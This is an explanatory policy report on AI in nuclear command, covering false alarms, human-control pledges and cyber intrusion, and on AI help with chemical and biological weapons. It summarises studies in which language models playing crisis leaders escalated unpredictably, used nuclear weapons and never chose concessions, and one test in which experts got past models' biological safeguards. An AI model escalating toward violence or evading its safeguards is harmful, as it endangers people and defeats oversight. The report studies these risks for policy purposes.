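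Duty officers then judge whether the signals show an attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and the radars had not confirmed them. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the alert. An AI system that merged all the sources into one assessment would work faster than these officers, but it could also remove the separate checks that helped them recognise the false alarms.

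In the advice stage, senior commanders would describe the attack to the president on a conference call and go through prepared options for responding. AI could compare the options or predict how the enemy would react. The Soviet Union used a computer model for a similar purpose in the early 1980s, when the KGB feared a surprise nuclear attack. The model scored Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100, and KGB analysts thought the country safe at a score of 60. According to a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisory board, the score had fallen to 45 by 1984. The KGB also ordered its stations abroad to look for signs of an attack, and some officers there reported signs they did not themselves believe. People made every decision in this system, but the model made an exaggerated fear seem like an objective measurement.

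The decision itself belongs to the president, who needs nobody's consent. This is where governments most readily agree that AI has no place. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Klare in 2019 that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command was the one area where he paused. Klare also records that Shanahan called starting a nuclear war the "ultimate human decision".

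Transmission means sending an authenticated order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union automated part of this step with Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff were dead, a crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the firing order to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had discussed a version without a crew but decided to keep the crew.

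Perimeter also provides the best argument for automation. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if an attack kills him has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI-based system of this kind for the United States because faster weapons leave the president too little time. But American submarines at sea already assure retaliation without a program that could mistake an accident for a war.

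### Promises about who decides

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge, but their wording differs in what it covers.

| Statement | Central wording | Does it cover warnings and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Yes, where an action counts as critical |
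| Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, with the same limit |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US law, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, all of them, but without legal force |
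| Trump and Xi, US account, November 2026 | No "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | No, and it does not name nuclear weapons |
| Trump and Xi, Chinese account, November 2026 | AI "remains under human control" | It names neither nuclear nor other weapons |

These texts differ mainly in the word "informing," which appears in the American, British and French statements of 2022. An early-warning satellite informs a decision, so those statements require people to be involved in handling its alarms. When President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they spoke only of the decision itself. Their understanding was still an advance, because China had not joined the 2022 statements, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to do so.

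Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly the next year. The First Committee approved its draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), refers to the whole command system, including the parts that produce warnings. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice. The Assembly noted the declarations by China, the United States, France and Britain, but had none to cite from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or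 North Korea.

Accounts differ on why the nuclear-armed states refused even a non-binding text. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a brief second-hand account, cites vague language that might restrict military development. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, sees their votes as a sign that they do not want others to regulate how they use nuclear weapons, but thinks the resolution has created a platform for further talks. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, gives more weight to the rivalry between the major powers and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

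The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes, and was the third in a row to fail. The parties therefore have no agreed text on AI in nuclear command. In June, many participants in the General Assembly's informal exchange in Geneva insisted that people must decide on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

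On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans them for its members, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine of those states stayed away from the conference. So the demand comes mostly from governments with no nuclear command systems to change.

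The most recent statements by the two strongest AI powers are also the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as The Straits Times reported. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's account therefore describes a proposal about AI in general rather than an agreement about military operations. The agreement Bessent described is wider than the 2024 understanding because it covers conventional war, but weaker because a person need only be "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military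 AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

### What an alarm is worth

A president who gives the launch order in person keeps all these promises about the decision, even if software produced the warning, estimated its reliability and ranked the responses. How much this matters depends on how far an alarm can be trusted. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

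A year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods. Suppose that in ordinary times the chance of a missile attack in any one of them is one in a million, or about 5 per cent a year, which is already a pessimistic assumption. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 quiet periods, or about once in two years. When an alarm sounds, the president has ten minutes to decide how to respond.

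Bayes' rule gives the probability that the attack is real:

P(attack | alarm) = d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

Here p is the prior chance of an attack, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. With these numbers, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is 0.00000099 / 0.00001099, or about 9 per cent. Over 200 years, such a system would raise about 105 false alarms and detect about ten real attacks, so roughly ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. A president who heard that the system was "99 per cent accurate" might believe that almost every alarm was real.

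| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Ordinary times, satellite alarm only | 9% |
| The same, with false alarms ten times rarer | 50% |
| Severe crisis, prior chance of one in 10,000 | 91% |
| Ordinary times, an independent radar confirms | 99.99% |
| Ordinary times, the radar detects nothing | 0.1% |
| Ordinary times, the radar confirms but shares one in five of the satellite's errors | 33% |

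The second row shows the case for AI in warning systems. A program that cut false alarms to a tenth, or about one every 19 years, would make each alarm far more informative. But an alarm would still have no better than an even chance of being real. Most officers on duty would also never have experienced a false alarm, and such officers are especially prone to automation bias.

The crisis figure shows how much advice matters, because the sensors are the same and only the belief about how likely an attack was before the alarm has changed. An AI system that reads intelligence reports and concludes that the enemy is mobilising could raise that belief a hundredfold, as the KGB's model might have done, and turn a probable false alarm into a probable attack. Even then, about one alarm in eleven would be false, and responding to a false alarm could kill millions of people.

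Confirmation by a second sensor is worth more than any improvement to the first, as long as the two fail for different reasons. The American military has long looked for confirmation from both satellites and radars, because clouds can fool an infrared sensor but not a radar. If one AI model processes both data streams, it can introduce the same error into both. The president's screen would show two confirmations whether the chance of a real attack was 99.99 per cent or 33 per cent.

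Waiting for the radar is therefore a good use of the ten minutes. If the radar takes six of them, the president has only four left to decide, but knows almost for certain whether the attack is real. Faster software could make time for this wait by shortening the work before it. Military planners could instead use the time saved to demand faster decisions, and a promise that humans decide would not prevent this. If the attack is real, land-based missiles might be lost during the wait, though submarines would survive.

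A better nuclear pledge could borrow from the provisions on reliability and human review that negotiators cut from the Geneva text on autonomous weapons on the last night of talks. For nuclear command, equivalent provisions would require that duty officers can always see data from two kinds of sensor that no shared model has processed, that software keeps every signal it rates as harmless, and that leaders know the system's record of false alarms. Other parts of the Geneva text suit nuclear command poorly, because a commander controls a loitering munition by setting limits before launch, while a president facing an alarm depends on choices that engineers made years earlier.

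The subtitle of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes the remaining task as making human control operational. Verifying that control would be hard because software is hard to inspect. But the nuclear case has two advantages over drones, which are that only nine states have to comply and that each has a strong interest in not starting a nuclear war by mistake. A government could publish its rules for keeping sensors separate without revealing how well the sensors work, and a rival might adopt the same rules because they are sensible.

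### Models and people in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues tested how language models behave when they, rather than people, choose how to act in a crisis. Models controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model controlling all eight in each simulation. Each day the agents chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the results. The researchers tested five models in a calm scenario, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. All five models sometimes escalated, even in the calm scenario, in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare and came most often from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions safely. In one case, the reason it generated for an attack was that its country had the weapons and should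 use them.

Better reasoning has not made newer models more cautious in every test. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in early 2026 in which three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it intended and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type designed for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose any of the several kinds of concession available. OpenAI's model was restrained when games had no fixed end but far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is a concern for using such a system in the ten minutes after an alarm.

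The study's design limits what the 95 per cent figure can prove, and Pravda.Ru repeats the figure without describing that design. The models were playing a strategy game with no real casualties, and they had learned from texts that include a great deal of fiction and theory in which crises escalate. They also played leaders, whereas a government would more plausibly use them to draft options. A model used this way would still narrow a president's choices if it never proposed a concession, possibly without anyone on the conference call noticing.

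Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to language models simulating such teams. The choices were similar overall, but the models differed from the experts in how much violence they treated as appropriate, and the difference depended on the model and the wording of its instructions. When models simulated the discussion within a team, the players agreed far too easily. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. Real teams argue, and a sceptical member's objections are a large part of what human judgement adds in a crisis.

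People do not reliably show restraint with nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that senior officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the game gave them reasons to. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt put volunteers in a virtual Oval Office, told them that some 300 Russian missiles were on their way, and gave them about 15 minutes to choose from a short list of military options. Around nine in ten of the 79 participants chose to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The officials were deciding whether to start a nuclear war, while the volunteers were told that an attack was under way. A human decision-maker is therefore a better safeguard against an aggressive plan than against a convincing false warning.

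### An intruder in the command network

Nuclear command also has a cybersecurity problem, because attackers can cause a false warning or block a true one. A state that wants to read a rival's military messages might break into a communications network, steal an administrator's password and install a hidden program that copies traffic. To remain useful, the program accepts new instructions, so its owners could also use it to delete messages or shut the network down on the day a war starts. Defenders who find the program can work out what it has done but not what its owners meant to do next.

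In peacetime the defenders would probably treat the program as espionage and remove it. In a crisis, their leaders would have to consider that the next launch order might not reach the missiles. They could wait, give junior commanders authority to launch on their own, or strike before the link fails. This pressure is the basis for Klare's warning that a state could mistake such interference for the start of a nuclear attack. Klare adds that the major powers use the same early-warning and communications systems for conventional and nuclear forces, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls entanglement. An attacker in a conventional war may want only to blind the enemy's air defences, but the victim also loses its warning of nuclear attack.

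AI adds to this danger. A stray agent like those of OpenAI and Anthropic could cause the same alarm, and AI inside the command system could be poisoned or deceived like any other military model. Reinhold and colleagues list cyber threats, unreliability and misaligned decisions among the main risks of AI in nuclear command, and better intelligence as a benefit.

The best evidence on how people react comes from another war game, which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with 580 players. Teams faced a crisis between two nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether a team had an exploit, a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the simple fear that vulnerability leads to early use. Teams with an exploit became overconfident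 and planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams delegated launch authority or automated it in advance. Cyber insecurity can therefore push a government towards the automation that the human-control pledges are meant to prevent.

### A rule against intrusion

Some experts have proposed that states agree not to enter one another's nuclear command systems, even to spy. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, suggested declaring these systems off limits in 2014, and Acton later argued for restraint among the United States, Russia and China. The ban has to include spying because the victim cannot distinguish it from preparation for sabotage. The UN's norm on critical infrastructure is not a substitute, because it does not cover mere presence in a network and protects services to the public rather than military systems.

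In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union set a partial precedent by agreeing to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if they saw signs of interference with these systems or their communications, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. The negotiators had jamming and technical faults in mind, but the wording applies equally well to computer intrusions. The agreement has no end date. It requires the parties to report interference but not to refrain from it, and China and the United States have no equivalent agreement.

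Sceptics object that nobody could verify a ban. A state cannot prove that it is absent from a rival's networks, just as it cannot prove that it holds no secret exploits. Supporters can reply that each state would check its own networks, so no foreign inspector would need access. Defenders might miss a hidden program at first, but their chance of having found it grows with time. If, hypothetically, they had a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any one year, they would have an 83 per cent chance of finding it within five. AI that searches networks for flaws and intruders could raise both chances. Defenders might still blame the wrong country, and a third state could plant a program to start a quarrel.

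The ban might also make some discoveries more alarming. A government that finds a spy program in its command network today can dismiss it as something every state does, but under a ban it would look like bad faith. Supporters of the ban would have to argue that intrusions would become rarer, and that a state that found one would have an agreed reason to demand an explanation over an existing hotline before doing anything else. That is plausible between governments that keep their hotlines open, but much less so when one of them has stopped answering.

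Deciding what the ban would cover is harder, because some systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The satellites that would detect a Russian nuclear strike also warned American troops of Iranian conventional missiles in January 2020. If the ban covered every shared system, armies could protect ordinary military networks by calling them nuclear, and rivals would not accept that. A precise list of protected systems would prevent this abuse but show an enemy what to attack. Supporters could propose a narrower rule that protects only the equipment for authorising and sending launch orders, defined by function so that no state has to list its systems. That rule would leave warning satellites open to intrusion, although they are the source of the false alarms that matter most.

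States could reduce the overlap between nuclear and battlefield communications without an agreement. Current US satellites for protected military communications carry both nuclear orders and battlefield messages, and the US Space Force plans to replace them with separate systems for each purpose. Separation costs money, but it makes a ban easier to define and an attack on the battlefield system less likely to look like an attack on the nuclear one. Pravda.Ru describes other measures states could take on their own, such as keeping launch systems off any network that runs analytical AI and passing intelligence to command centres only through data diodes, which physically restrict information to one direction. A diode would stop an intruder from extracting secrets or controlling a hidden program from outside, but it would still let in false data, and Stuxnet reached a similarly isolated network.

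Governments also want to keep the option of intruding. Spying on a rival's command network can calm a crisis by showing that the rival is not preparing to launch, and the New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Washington is unlikely to promise to leave North Korean launch systems alone. A promise limited to the United States, Russia and China is more realistic, because each has enough weapons that would survive an attack to make disabling its command systems too risky. Even without such a promise, each government could require its leader's personal approval for any operation that might touch a nuclear command system, so that no intelligence officer or AI agent could begin one without the leader's knowledge.

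## Chemical and biological weapons: rules on purpose and limits on access

Almost every state has renounced chemical and biological weapons, so governments do not need to agree on who may order their use. They worry instead that AI will help somebody make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbid making these weapons, but neither limits access to the AI models that might help someone do so. Many of the ideas for such limits come from cybersecurity.

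### A ban that depends on purpose

The general purpose criterion in both the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) makes a substance a weapon if someone holds it for a hostile purpose. The CWC applies this test to all chemicals that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The ban also covers development, so a state that began to develop an AI-designed nerve agent as a weapon would break the CWC before it had made a usable amount.

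The CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these only determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. So when Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the attack was illegal even though Novichoks were not on any schedule until the following year. Britain considers it highly likely that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was killed in 2024 with epibatidine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog, was not on a schedule either.

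The purpose criterion is hard to verify because inspectors have to infer purpose from the types and quantities of chemicals. A tonne of sarin has no innocent explanation, but a few grams of a new molecule might, since its maker can call it a failed drug or a sample for testing gas masks. AI makes it easier to propose such molecules, and inspectors have no record of normal use to compare them with.

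Work done only on a computer is harder still to judge. The BWC forbids states to develop biological weapons but does not mention research, and neither treaty requires anyone to declare what they design on a computer. A company that publishes a model without hostile intent breaks neither treaty, even if a poisoner later uses it. Governments must outlaw such use by people on their territory, and since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required this of all states, including those outside the treaties. But governments have no international instructions on what to require of the model's developer.

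### What the autonomous weapons text could add

The Geneva report on autonomous weapons does not ban a technology as such either. But its rule is of a different kind, because armies may lawfully use most autonomous weapons but may never use chemical weapons.

| | Chemical and biological treaties | Autonomous weapons report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What defines the weapon | The purpose for which someone holds the agent | What the system can do, whatever its designers intended |
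| What is banned | All hostile purposes | Uses that humanitarian law already forbids |
| Stages covered | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use | Use, since delegates removed the clause on making and transferring |
| Rule on human decisions | None | Control and human judgement over use |
| Legal force | Binding | Non-binding |

The Geneva text therefore adds nothing to the bans themselves. A nerve agent attack, by drone or any other means, is illegal whether or not a person approved it or chose the target.

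The text's approach to human control could be useful earlier, in the laboratory. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the chemical weapons inspectorate's scientific advisers, describes AI agents that pursue a broad goal for long periods and try several routes at once. If connected to an automated laboratory, such an agent might make something highly toxic that nobody had asked for. The general purpose criterion handles this case badly because no one had a hostile purpose. The commander in the earlier example controlled her munition through limits she set before launch, and a laboratory could control an agent in the same way by listing what it may make and requiring a named person to approve anything else. National safety rules could require this without changing the treaties.

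### From 40,000 molecules to trials in a laboratory

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, ran an experiment that alarmed arms control experts. The company used a model that proposed new drugs and was designed to avoid toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers reversed the model to favor toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were new, and others were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, that the researchers had not given it as examples. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues published the result in 2022 as a warning.

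The researchers did not make the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as the model predicted. A weapon also has to be stable and possible to produce, which the model did not establish. States that want a nerve agent already have recipes for several, so a new molecule would appeal mainly to someone who hoped to evade the schedules and detectors built for known agents. The OPCW's advisers cite the experiment as evidence that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemistry, but they do not measure by how much.

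Researchers have measured more in biology, mostly with general models like those behind chatbots. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio published a test of practical virology problems. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent, outperforming 94 per cent of the experts. The next month Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help to people with basic training, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

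Later studies also found that AI helped novices. Britain's AISI reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus. In a study led by the company Scale AI, published in February 2026, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as those without it. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

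All of these tests took place on paper or a screen. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of laboratory work. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the language models of the time. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the central sequence of tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

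Even a small gain per task could matter if it applied to every task. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If AI raised the chance at each step to 60 per cent, the total would be about 8 per cent. But if the novice cannot do one of the steps at all, help with the other four changes nothing. Active Site's trial cannot show which case is closer to reality, and today's models are much stronger than those its participants used.

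Experts may gain more, because they can carry out what a model proposes. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), scientists have used AI to design complete viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The scientists, from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, tested about 300 designs in the laboratory and found 16 that worked.

### Why a weapon is still hard to make

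Sceptics think that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, found that they depended on skills that people learn from one another in the laboratory and that written instructions convey poorly. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the 1990s harmed nobody as far as investigators could tell. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than the sect intended. A weapon maker also has to obtain materials, produce enough of the agent, keep it effective and deliver it without being caught.

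UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*, a summary of a Washington Post report from August 2026, describes growing concern in the White House but adds that experts still see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biological systems. Lewis (2026) goes further in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissing calls for an international agreement on the subject as "disconnected from reality".

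The best reply to the sceptics is that AI may now supply some of the practical skill they consider decisive. SecureBio's questions were about experiments that had gone wrong, the kind of problem a novice would once have taken to an experienced colleague. Automation may also replace some of the handwork. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had run more than 36,000 harmless experiments and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 per cent. People still prepared the materials and maintained the machines.

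Delivery is also less of an obstacle for a contagious disease, which spreads by itself, than for a poison, which has to reach each victim. A small chance of success with a contagious agent therefore worries governments more than a larger chance with a chemical one. Aum Shinrikyo's failure is reassuring about the average terrorist group, but a group with a few skilled biologists might be able to use AI for just the steps it cannot do itself.

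For chemical weapons, the recent record supports the sceptics. Britain told the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026 that AI could "change the nature and prevalence of the threat", but it called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty. It accused Russian forces of using riot control agents, which are tear gas and similar irritants, against Ukrainian troops. Police may use these agents but armies may not use them in war, and they can be made without AI.

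### Disclosure and testing

In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, followed this practice in biology. Companies that make DNA to order commonly check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence. The team found that some of the programs used for these checks missed versions of toxins that AI had redesigned. They alerted government agencies and the programs' makers, and worked with the makers for about ten months to improve the programs. Afterwards the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team published its findings in October 2025 but gave the sensitive data to a non-profit that vets anyone who asks for it.

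Disclosure worked there because the flaw was in software, which its maker could patch. If AI revealed a weakness in the human immune system, no one could issue a patch. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, a record speed. At the end of 2021, more than three billion people had still not received a dose. Defenders might need years to protect people against a newly described threat, while an attacker could start studying the description immediately.

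A rule that ends in full publication is therefore wrong for some biological findings. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind three months later, and the journals published the work in full. Governments still have no agreed international procedure for such cases.

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Testers can break fully into a copy of a company's network, but they cannot responsibly make a pathogen to complete the equivalent test in biology. They rely instead on quizzes, written plans and harmless organisms, so the evidence on how much AI helps people make biological weapons is indirect. If a government made dangerous agents to test its defences, it could claim a protective purpose, but its rivals might not believe it.

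The method works better for testing a model's safeguards, because the testers only need to see whether the model gives a forbidden answer. AISI tested the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. Its experts got around both, but the first took them about ten minutes and the second more than seven hours.

### Access to models and their weights

Just as Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies first, developers could give their strongest biological models first to vaccine makers and public health laboratories. The benefit would be smaller than in cybersecurity because the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only months, at least in cyber operations, and a new vaccine usually takes longer to develop. Early access would help most with defences that can be improved as quickly as software, such as detectors and the programs that check DNA orders.

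Developers would also have to decide whom to trust. Legitimate biologists are harder to identify than software companies because they work in thousands of universities, hospitals and firms. The OPCW's advisers suggest that sellers of chemical design tools verify a user's identity and, where appropriate, affiliation and purpose, but note that some of these tools are available with little or no verification.

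Internationally, such checks would run into an old dispute over export controls. The BWC and the CWC both promise their members cooperation in peaceful science, and importing countries have long complained that exporters use security as a reason to refuse them goods. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists transfer controls among the most contested subjects in the current talks on the BWC. Many delegations would see a list of countries approved for AI models as another export control.

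Protecting a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, is the cyber practice that carries over most directly, because weights are stored as files regardless of what the model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights. But these measures protect only models whose owners keep the weights private. Universities publish many specialised biological models for other scientists to use, and Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only about 3 per cent of some 370 biological models had any safeguards.

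Developers who intend to publish a model can try to control what it learns. The team behind Evo, the family of models used to design the bacterial viruses, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. In August 2025 the research group EleutherAI and AISI reported that a language model trained without certain biological texts resisted long attempts to teach it the missing material and lost little of its other abilities. The model could still use such material when someone included it in a question. Filtering therefore hinders a novice more than an expert who has the data.

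### Reports and orders

When a company reports a cyberattack promptly, others can look for the same intruder in their own networks within hours. Public health has a similar, older system. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. But an outbreak leaves much poorer evidence of its cause than a cyberattack leaves in server records. Experts still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and President Trump blamed it on "reckless experiments overseas" in a speech quoted by The Washington Times (2025).

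AI companies could report earlier signs, such as a user who repeatedly tries to get help with a pathogen. The OPCW's advisers want the agency to draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, including unusual patterns of questions on chemical design platforms. Most people who ask strange questions are students, novelists or chemists, so requiring companies to report each of them would give officials too many false leads to check. Governments also need staff who can judge the reports. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's term, and UNN describes the current group as small, with one member who has no access to classified information.

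Checking DNA orders resembles scanning email for malicious attachments, but it is easier to block a weapon maker who starts from a digital design, because they still need physical material, whereas a hacker can write and run code without anyone's help. A fairly small number of companies make most custom DNA, and many of them have voluntarily checked orders and customers since 2009.

The checks are uneven, however. In one American test, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have raised questions. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that check orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for these rules within 90 days, but none appeared by the deadline. One supplier's checks also achieve little if a customer it turns away can go to a less careful supplier or buy a machine to make the DNA themselves.

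AI weakens the checks by producing sequences unlike any on a list. The team that repaired the checking programs dealt with altered versions of known toxins, whose likely effects they could predict. An entirely new protein would be harder to judge, because suppliers would need to know what its sequence does, and scientists often cannot tell that from the sequence alone.

Chemistry has no single checkpoint like the DNA order, because a weapon maker can buy ingredients from many suppliers who sell them for ordinary uses. The OPCW's advisers see a possible checkpoint in "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the work. A RAND study they cite found 15 organisations offering such services. Customers never handle the chemicals, so a government that watches only purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss what they make. But the laboratory's owner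 sees every instruction and can refuse it. With so few owners, a common rule on identifying customers and keeping records should be feasible.

Because nobody can vaccinate people in advance against an unknown pathogen, access limits cannot be the main defence. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention as one of five tasks, alongside detecting an outbreak, finding out who caused it, responding and recovering. Most of these tasks would help as much against a natural epidemic, so governments can justify them without knowing how much AI has raised the risk.

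### AI at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The OPCW has taken up AI faster than the other treaty bodies. In April 2024 it consulted outside experts. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group, reports that they included people from IBM and Google DeepMind. That October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat with 190 participants from 46 member states. The OPCW's working group of 15 experts met throughout 2025, including once in Shanghai, and made 16 recommendations in its March 2026 report.

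Several of the group's recommendations concern the inspectors' own work. The group wants software that turns old and new declarations into searchable data and flags inconsistencies, with an expert reviewing every record. It also wants simulated chemical plants for training, a chatbot on a system with no outside connection, and more staff who understand AI. In a separate programme, a British defence laboratory has been developing AI that compares the chemical signatures of samples, which could help trace where an agent came from.

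To address misuse, the group also recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that do not check their users, and raise the treaty's requirements with them. The OPCW would have to keep the list confidential, since it would also help would-be poisoners find these tools.

A riskier proposal from the experts is that the OPCW explore using AI to map chemicals that resemble known warfare agents, predict their properties and find new ways to make them, including from ingredients that no treaty controls. Inspectors could then prepare their instruments for agents that nobody has yet used. But the result would resemble the 2022 list of 40,000 molecules, with production routes attached, and would be far more valuable to a thief than a list of company names. If the OPCW goes ahead, it will need to protect its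 results as AI companies need to protect their model weights, and probably to prevent any one person from seeing all the results.

The OPCW can act on such advice partly because no single state has a veto. Its members try to reach consensus, but they can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the agency identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In November 2026 Britain asked for a similar finding on the use of tear gas in Ukraine.

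### A verification system without data

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the treaty's parties to spend less time analysing the proposal and more time using the political opening. The speech did create an opening, because the United States had ended the last attempt at a verification protocol in 2001. On 25 September the Kremlin's spokesman also welcomed the idea as a constructive step, according to Devdiscourse's *Russia Backs Global Ban on Biological Weapons*.

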